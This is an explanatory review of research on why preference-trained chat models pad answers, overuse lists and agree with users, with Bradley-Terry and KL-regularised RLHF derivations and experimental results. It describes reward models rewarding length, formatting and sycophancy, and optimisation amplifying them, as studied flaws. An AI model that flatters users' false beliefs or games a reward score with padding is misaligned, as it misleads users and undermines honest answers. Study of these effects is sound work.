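Models may also pad their answers because they are uncertain, which has little to do with anyone's taste for long answers. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) use the term "verbosity compensation" for when a model is told to be concise but still gives an answer that could be shorter without losing information. They compare this to the way people hesitate when they aren't sure.

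Researchers gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three tokens, and told the models to answer with a single phrase if possible. Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose. Llama 3 70B had the lowest rate, averaging 13.6% verbose replies across five datasets. GPT-4o averaged 29.4%, ranging from 15% on general-knowledge questions to 50.4% on questions about books and films.

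The researchers then sorted verbose replies that were at least partly wrong into five types:

- repeating the question
- being vague, as in "It is very large" when the question was about the size of a dataset and the answer was 3,029
- listing several candidates, as in "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about bunny costumes
- adding detail
- adding formatting

Verbose replies usually scored worse on recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. Their recall averaged about 12 points lower than that of concise replies, although the measure if anything favours longer replies. On questions about research papers, recall was 42% for verbose replies and 63% for concise ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash was one exception, as its verbose replies did better on the questions about books and films.

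Zhang and colleagues checked four models for uncertainty and found that it was higher in longer replies. They explain this by how a reply begins. If the answer is 16.5 and uncertainty is fairly low, the number is the most probable opening. If uncertainty is high, the probability is spread over many tokens, and a safe opening such as "Average" can be the most probable. The model then has to continue because a reply can't end there.

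This account doesn't depend on a rater, because it follows from how models choose one token after another. However, most of the models had already been through preference training, so the experiment can't show how much they would have padded without it. Difficult questions also cause both uncertainty and mistakes, so cutting the padding wouldn't make the answers right. The threshold for verbosity is also strict, so even "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counts as verbose.

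Length can still be a useful warning sign. When the researchers passed every verbose reply from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o for a second attempt, the share of verbose replies to the questions about research papers fell from 64% to 17%. With GPT-4o alone, the share was 32%.

A vague message leaves it unclear what the user wants, and listing possibilities would cover that uncertainty too. This might be why many of the models that Borisov and colleagues tested wrote such long replies to messages like "help", but nobody has tested the connection.

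### How much each stage adds

Zhao and colleagues also list the average length of replies to the AlpacaEval instructions for models built on Llama 2 7B. Some had only supervised tuning, and others also had preference training.

| Supervised examples | Preference data | Mean reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | None | 586 |
| Evol-Instruct, 70,000 | None | 850 |
| LIMA, 1,000 | None | 1,360 |
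| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | None | 1,810 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 27,000 | 3 million | 1,479 |
| Tülu 2 DPO, 326,000 | 64,000 | 1,663 |

The choice of examples alone tripled reply length, and the wordiest model in the table had no preference training, so preference training isn't necessary for long replies. But we can't use the table to work out how much length preference training adds, because the models learned from different examples. Measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, and Lambert's two Tülu 3 answers are only a single pair. Borisov and colleagues do cite research in which DPO lengthened replies.

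Preference training may add a kind of length that the examples didn't teach. InstructGPT's human-written examples were short, yet when someone asked the finished model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. It then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density before mentioning the possibility of "completely obliterating" the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

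## Why longer, listed and agreeable answers win comparisons

A preference pair usually records a rater's choice but not the reason for it, so a reward model can reward features the raters didn't care about.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them in pairs. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it says

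$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a one-point lead for A means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over all pairs. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change it much more than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

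Only the difference between the scores matters, so whatever the two answers share cancels out. If both give the right dose of a painkiller, the dose can't explain the rater's choice, and the reward model learns from the remaining differences, such as tone, length or layout. Good chat models often agree on the main facts, so style can strongly influence which answer wins.

Suppose that only one answer in each pair has a list, and raters choose it 65.5% of the time (a real figure, from a study described below). If nothing else about the answers helps to predict the choice, the best-fitting reward model gives every list a bonus of

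$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

Raters may have preferred the answers with lists because those answers were also more complete. A reward model that can detect completeness will base some of the reward on it, but one that can't will reward the list itself. Because a reward model takes the prompt as input, it could learn that lists suit recipes better than condolences, but only if the training pairs include enough of both.

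*From Lists to Emojis* shows that a small number of preference pairs can bias a reward model towards formatted answers. The researchers removed every answer with the format being tested from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which both answers had the same content but only the preferred one used bold type or a list. They trained reward models on this modified dataset and tested them on 200 matched pairs for each format. A model unaffected by formatting would score the formatted version higher 50% of the time.

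| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had about 72,000 pairs before the removals, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had removed all the examples that could have counteracted the effect, whereas in ordinary data some of the rejected answers have lists too.

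Existing models also had format biases, though not all had the same ones. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version in 89.5% of matched pairs and the list version in 75.75%. One reward model favoured bold type 98% of the time and was neutral on lists. Another favoured lists 68.5% of the time, rising to 84% after its developers retrained it to remove several other biases.

What raters are asked may also matter. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset by rating answers separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset's preferred and rejected answers differed less in format than those in datasets whose raters gave one overall preference, and a model trained on UltraFeedback with DPO showed no preference for bold type or lists.

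### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

In ordinary data, a long answer differs from a short one in many ways at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate these differences by having GPT-4o rewrite answers. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. Most queries were real questions from Chatbot Arena, but those for sycophancy had to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

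GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that neither had the advantage of being an untouched original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers also gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and to three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

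The reward models scored the version structured with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The reward models also favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. The gap was similar for jargon, which the reward models favoured in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%.

The LLM judges also favoured length more than people did, and they favoured sycophancy much more, choosing the more agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they often chose it in different pairs. They disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

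The human judgments on length were noisy. The reported agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three raters picking between the two versions at random would be unanimous on one in four, though these raters could also vote for a tie. But noise should push the result towards 50%, so it can't explain why people chose the longer version only a third of the time.

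Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace this gap to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, raters chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it.

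This explanation works well for lists but less well for length. In the training sample, raters' choices were related to length much as they were in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned against longer answers. So those choices alone don't seem to explain why the reward models favoured longer answers. The bias may partly come from the language models that developers turn into reward models, but the study didn't test this.

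### Repairing the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the biases out of the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original label, so the plain answer was still marked as preferred. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for lists and jargon.

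The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the reward models favoured it | How often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
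| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

After the repair, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the improvement was on jargon and vagueness. The repaired models favoured length less often, but there is little evidence that they agreed with people more about which long answers were better. That isn't surprising, since the new pairs penalise length without showing when it is a fault. The models had started at or slightly below the human level in favouring lists and sycophancy, so after the repair they favoured both less than people do.

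A combined fix for length, jargon and vagueness lowered the preference for longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human figure.

### Do people simply like long answers?

A common explanation for wordy chat models is that raters like long answers and the models learned to write them. Some data fits this. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160.

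Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a language model to compare the answers in such pairs on a range of traits, then checked which traits went with people's votes. Scores run from −1 to 1. If every pair differed on a trait, a score of 0.17 would mean the preferred answer had more of it 58.5% of the time. In the Arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. Conciseness scored −0.09. In another dataset, where several annotators labelled the same pairs, verbosity scored about 0.31 with experts, 0.37 with non-experts and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo.

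But longer answers don't always win. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic released in 2022, preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. When Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, people mostly chose the shorter version.

The most likely explanation is that people respond to the information that usually comes with length. A longer answer on Chatbot Arena often includes an extra example or a step that a shorter one leaves out, while artificially lengthening an answer mostly adds words. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument, described earlier, that judges reward information more than length itself.

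An experiment with lawyers suggests that even experts can be swayed by length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between the results. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then had the model rewrite the worse document so that it was longer than the best one by about as much as it had been shorter. When twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 of their comparisons, their preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

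Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a part that doesn't, $Q$, on the assumption that reversing the lengths reverses only $L$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about two thirds of the best document's advantage was associated with its length. The researchers caution that a longer legal analysis may contain more useful analysis, and that the second version of the weaker document may have been better as well as longer. Still, the lawyers ended up slightly preferring work that the model had been instructed to make lower quality. The confidence interval for the drop is wide (11 to 41 points), but it excludes zero.

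LLM judges often favour longer answers more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as ties. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers much more than people did, although two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested LLM judges on medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better.

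Raters reward length when it seems to add substance, but they can't always check whether it does. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of the scoring rubric.

### Why agreement wins

The best-known evidence that preference data rewards sycophancy dates from 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as how truthful, polite or concise they were, and how well they matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the raters' choices with

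$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score made up of readable parts, and each $\alpha_i$ measures how much a feature counts.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so 23 rough labels were almost as accurate as the full model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* later reported, similarly, that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal in seven datasets.

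Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred, and no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The researchers compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user against bare corrections and corrections that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction,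 but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, since a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts. Even so, the result suggests that brevity can make a truthful answer less convincing. "No, that's a myth" is correct, but it gives a rater who doesn't know the subject no reason to believe it.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointed out that when a user says something true, the better answer will usually agree. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model grade answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and also judge whether each user's claim was valid. The answers came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

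| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

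Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more validating one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF, the data that Sharma and colleagues used, the gap was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This is good evidence that raters don't simply want models to flatter users.

However, a reward model trained on thousands of pairs where agreement won and the user was right may come to favor agreement in general, even when the user is wrong, just as it may come to favor lists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

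The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as "my sister had no right to be upset", is more worrying because the user may be badly wrong about another person. Arena voters favoured validation of these claims more strongly than validation of true factual claims. The gap in the Arena data also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9, so it would be a mistake to generalise from either dataset.

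### Choosing an answer and needing one

Arena voters ask their own questions, and they showed the strongest taste for undeserved validation, so paid raters judging other people's questions can't be the whole explanation for these results. In Community Alignment, the people who chose between answers had also nearly always written the prompts, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes, but the taste almost vanished. Asking people to judge answers to their own questions therefore doesn't reliably fix or cause the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the framing matters. Arena asks visitors which model did better, while Community Alignment sets out to study people's values.

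A comparison also makes omissions easier to notice. The woman whose mother has dementia would usually get only one reply, so if it were the short one, she probably wouldn't notice the thirty points it leaves out.

The lawyers' experiment offers some indirect support for this. In it, the lawyers also scored single documents against a checklist written by legal experts. They identified the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time when they compared two directly, but only 54.2% of the time when they used the checklist. Yang and colleagues count this in favour of comparisons, which also took less than half the time. But the document meant to be better was almost always longer, and a difference in length is easiest to see when two documents are side by side. Some of the advantage of comparing may come from the length bias that the follow-up experiment found.

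Raters also have less reason to read carefully. They only have to pick a winner, while someone who needs an answer has to find the useful part and act on it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people vote between chat models, warns that some voters may go by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully, in which case a long answer takes them no more effort than a short one.

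Pairwise votes also slightly discourage some habits that would help when a model lacks information. In the Arena data analysed by Findeis and colleagues, ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03, and acknowledging uncertainty or limitations scored −0.05. Many closing questions are routine offers of more help and deserve to count against a reply, but a single overall vote doesn't separate these from questions needed for a good answer.

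### Raters under strain

A rater's own state might affect the labels too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who rate answers under sustained stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate acknowledgment and unconditional validation and are slow to turn to advice. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data showing that it happens.

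They express the idea by letting the Bradley-Terry scores depend on the rater's state $s$:

$$P_s(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)$$

A reward model isn't given the rater's state, so it learns from the average over all raters. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing answer A by $\delta$, the overall share of labels favouring A rises by $f\delta$. For example, if strain affects a fifth of the labels and shifts those choices by 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. The reward model then learns a reward gap of about 0.12 between the two answers, roughly a fifth of the list bonus calculated above.

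Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this shift, because the error is always in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree might not reveal it either, because raters who share a contractor, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material could all shift together. The paper gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real correlation.

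The evidence that the work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described violent material, heavy quotas and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that little is known about conditions for the people who compare chat models' answers. It is also unclear how stress would affect their ratings. A rater worn out by distressing conversations might want warmth in every reply, but might just as easily become impatient with it.

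The paper's most direct prediction is that raters prefer unconditional validation more as they see more distressing material. Only companies that hold rating histories could check this. For outsiders, the paper proposes measuring how models respond to 200 prompts, some neutral and others about grief, abuse or loneliness. A pilot would compare three versions of Tülu 3 8B from successive stages of training, which could show whether preference training makes validation more common in replies to distress. The pilot couldn't show whether strained raters were the cause, particularly since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model.

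## How optimisation turns a small preference into a strong habit

A reward model may score replies only slightly higher for using lists or agreeing with the user. How often the chat model then does these things depends on how hard developers train it to raise its score.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

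The expectation is the average score of the policy's answers $y$. The KL term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty dominates and the model barely changes, and when $\beta$ is large, the score dominates.

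The best policy has an exact formula. Each answer starts from its old probability, which the formula multiplies by an exponential of the answer's score:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) + \log Z\big)$, and put that into the objective. The objective becomes

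$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta\big)$$

Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so no other policy does as well.

If one answer scores a point higher than another, optimisation multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^\beta$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 55 when $\beta$ is 4. DPO uses the same formula to replace the score in the Bradley-Terry model with $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, so it needs no separate reward model. DPO can lengthen answers too.

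### Any feature that goes with a high score becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues used this solution to work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. Let $g(y)$ be any number that describes an answer, such as 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z}$$

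Subtracting the old average, and remembering that $Z$ is itself the average of $e^{\beta r}$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[g\,e^{\beta r}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher $e^{\beta r}$. So a feature becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur with higher scores among the starting model's own answers.

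Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to agreement, but the proof only needs $g$ to be bounded. So $g$ could also be 1 for an answer with a list and 0 otherwise, or the number of words, which is bounded because developers cap reply length. The theorem also holds when the reward model doesn't respond to the feature itself. If lists merely tend to appear in answers that score well for their content, optimisation will make lists more common too.

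For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the result is simplest in terms of odds. Let $p$ be the share of answers with the feature before optimisation and $p_\beta$ the share afterwards. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among answers that have the feature, and $m_0$ the average among those that don't. Then

$$\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Optimisation can't make a kind of answer appear if the starting model never produces it, and a rare kind can stay rare. If the starting model gives a very short reply to upsetting news once in a thousand times, multiplying the odds of such a reply by 13 raises its share to only 1.3%.

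Stronger optimisation can reverse a habit that weaker optimisation strengthens. When $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$, so its direction depends on average scores. When $\beta$ is large, the exponential gives far more weight to the few best answers. Suppose that every answer endorsing a false belief scores 1, while corrections score 0, except for one in a hundred, which scores 5. At $\beta = 1$, agreement becomes slightly more common. At $\beta = 2$, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate, and the model mostly corrects the user.

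### A worked example with lists

The 65.5% preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in training data gives each list a bonus of about 0.64, as calculated earlier. If answers with and without lists are otherwise equally good, then $m_1/m_0 = (0.655/0.345)^\beta \approx e^{0.64\beta}$. If 30% of the starting model's answers have lists, the odds at $\beta = 1$ become

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.81$$

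which is a share of about 45%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Strength of optimisation, β | Lists if 5% of answers had them at first | If 30% did | If 50% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 45% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 16% | 61% | 78% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% | 93% |

If half the model's answers have lists before optimisation and $\beta$ is 1, the optimised model uses lists exactly as often as raters chose them. Stronger optimisation makes it use lists more often than that. At $\beta = 4$ it uses them 93% of the time, even though raters rejected them in more than a third of those pairs.

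Suppose the starting model used lists in only 5% of its replies to messages like the one from the woman whose mother has dementia, as in the 5% column. If the reward model had learned the same bonus for lists on every kind of prompt, lists would appear in 41% of those replies at $\beta = 4$, even if the raters had not preferred lists in such replies.

The example assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that every list earns the same bonus, and that the rest of the score has the same distribution with and without a list. In practice, a list may come with better or worse content. Researchers also often choose a much weaker penalty than the one in the example. *From Lists to Emojis* used a DPO setting equivalent to $\beta = 10$, at which the formula predicts that an initial 30% would grow to over 99%. Actual training stops before the optimum, so the percentages aren't forecasts.

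### What happened when researchers trained on a biased score

*From Lists to Emojis* also tested the later step, from reward model to chat model. It used the reward models it had biased with small numbers of added pairs, and a baseline trained without those pairs, to score answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the best- and worst-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO.

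Llama already used a lot of bold type and lists, and training with any of the reward models increased both. Even the baseline reward model did so, although its bias towards bold type was fairly small and it was nearly neutral on lists. This may be because Llama's better answers already tended to have lists, so choosing answers for their content also meant choosing more answers with lists.

The next experiment compared a single pass of DPO with three rounds, using a starting model with lighter formatting and a reward model biased towards both bold type and lists. In each round, the current chat model wrote new answers to another 20,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. After one round the bias was about as strong as after a single pass over all 60,000 prompts, and the later rounds made it much stronger. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, also produced more bias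 than the single pass.

The formula suggests why repetition has this effect. Each round of the three-round experiment measured the penalty relative to the model the previous round produced. If the reward model stays the same, the exponentials multiply, so three ideal rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same result as one at $\beta = 3$. In the example above, that would raise lists from 30% to 75%, although no single round would move the model far from where it started that round.

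### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the chat model's weights. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other $N-1$ answers must all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. The change in a feature is therefore

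$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

The choice depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Suppose that 30% of answers contain a list and that these always score slightly higher than the rest. The software then returns a list whenever at least one of the $N$ answers has one, which happens 76% of the time with four answers and 99.7% of the time with sixteen. In real samples, differences in content would usually outweigh such a small bonus.

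### Testing the theory on agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with false beliefs, and whether optimisation then makes such agreement more common. They used trivia and similar questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier answer. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

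For each question, a chat model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Results were similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then split the questions by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and applied best-of-$N$ sampling with a different chat model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the theory, because the same procedure moved sycophancy in opposite directions, in line with the scores.

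The researchers also found that a public model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. This comparison is harder to interpret because the model may have learned from a reward model other than the three they tested, and those three favoured correction on most questions.

The experiment also doesn't completely separate agreement from style. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in length, confidence or warmth, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length. Some of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore be a reward for longer or warmer answers.

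### When raters' preferences produce a reward for agreement

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds with which raters choose agreement. This differs from asking which kind of answer wins more often. Suppose that raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the agreeing answer is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds are

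$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

so under weak optimisation the model would become slightly less agreeable. A few emphatic rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons in which agreement is badly wrong, although raters have to recognise that it is.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the reward for agreement will be larger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares a mistaken belief in the prompt will prefer answers that confirm it. The comparison of Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment, described earlier, gives this only mixed support.

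### A penalty for agreement

The theory also gives a correction. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts that express a false belief, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$$

The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. For agreement to stay at its old level, this must bring $m_1$ down to $m_0$, so

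$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

If correction already scores better than agreement, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary RLHF result. The same algebra works for lists. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.64 at every value of $\beta$, which cancels the bonus.

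Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty shared by all prompts that contain a false belief.

To use either version, developers need to detect agreement reliably and know that the user is wrong. They can do this for a question about muscle and fat. But the woman who plans to resign hasn't stated anything false, so the penalty wouldn't apply to praise for her plan. Even where the penalty applies, it only stops agreement from increasing, so a model that was sycophantic after instruction tuning would stay that way. Optimisation may also produce answers that endorse the user's view in ways the detector misses.

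### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provided the clearest early evidence that optimisation lengthens answers. They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions with upvotes as labels. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one answer when told to be helpful and the other when told to be unhelpful.

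To see how much of the gain in reward came with length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after PPO within each bin. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all. In its place they used a score that depended only on an answer's length, $\ell$, and a target length, $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer got the top score of 1 if it matched the target length, regardless of its content. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

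| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of ordinary PPO against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with the length-only score | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate from picking the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

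On WebGPT, all but about 2% of the reward gain was associated with length. The 2% is a rough estimate because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. With a heavier KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share of the gain not associated with length was 15%. On Stack, more of the gain came from other features, probably because answers were already close to the length limit.

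Measured by win rate, a score based on length alone reproduced nearly all of the apparent improvement from learned reward models. But the judges were language models simulating humans, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour length themselves. The result may therefore reflect the judges' preference for length as much as the effect of training.

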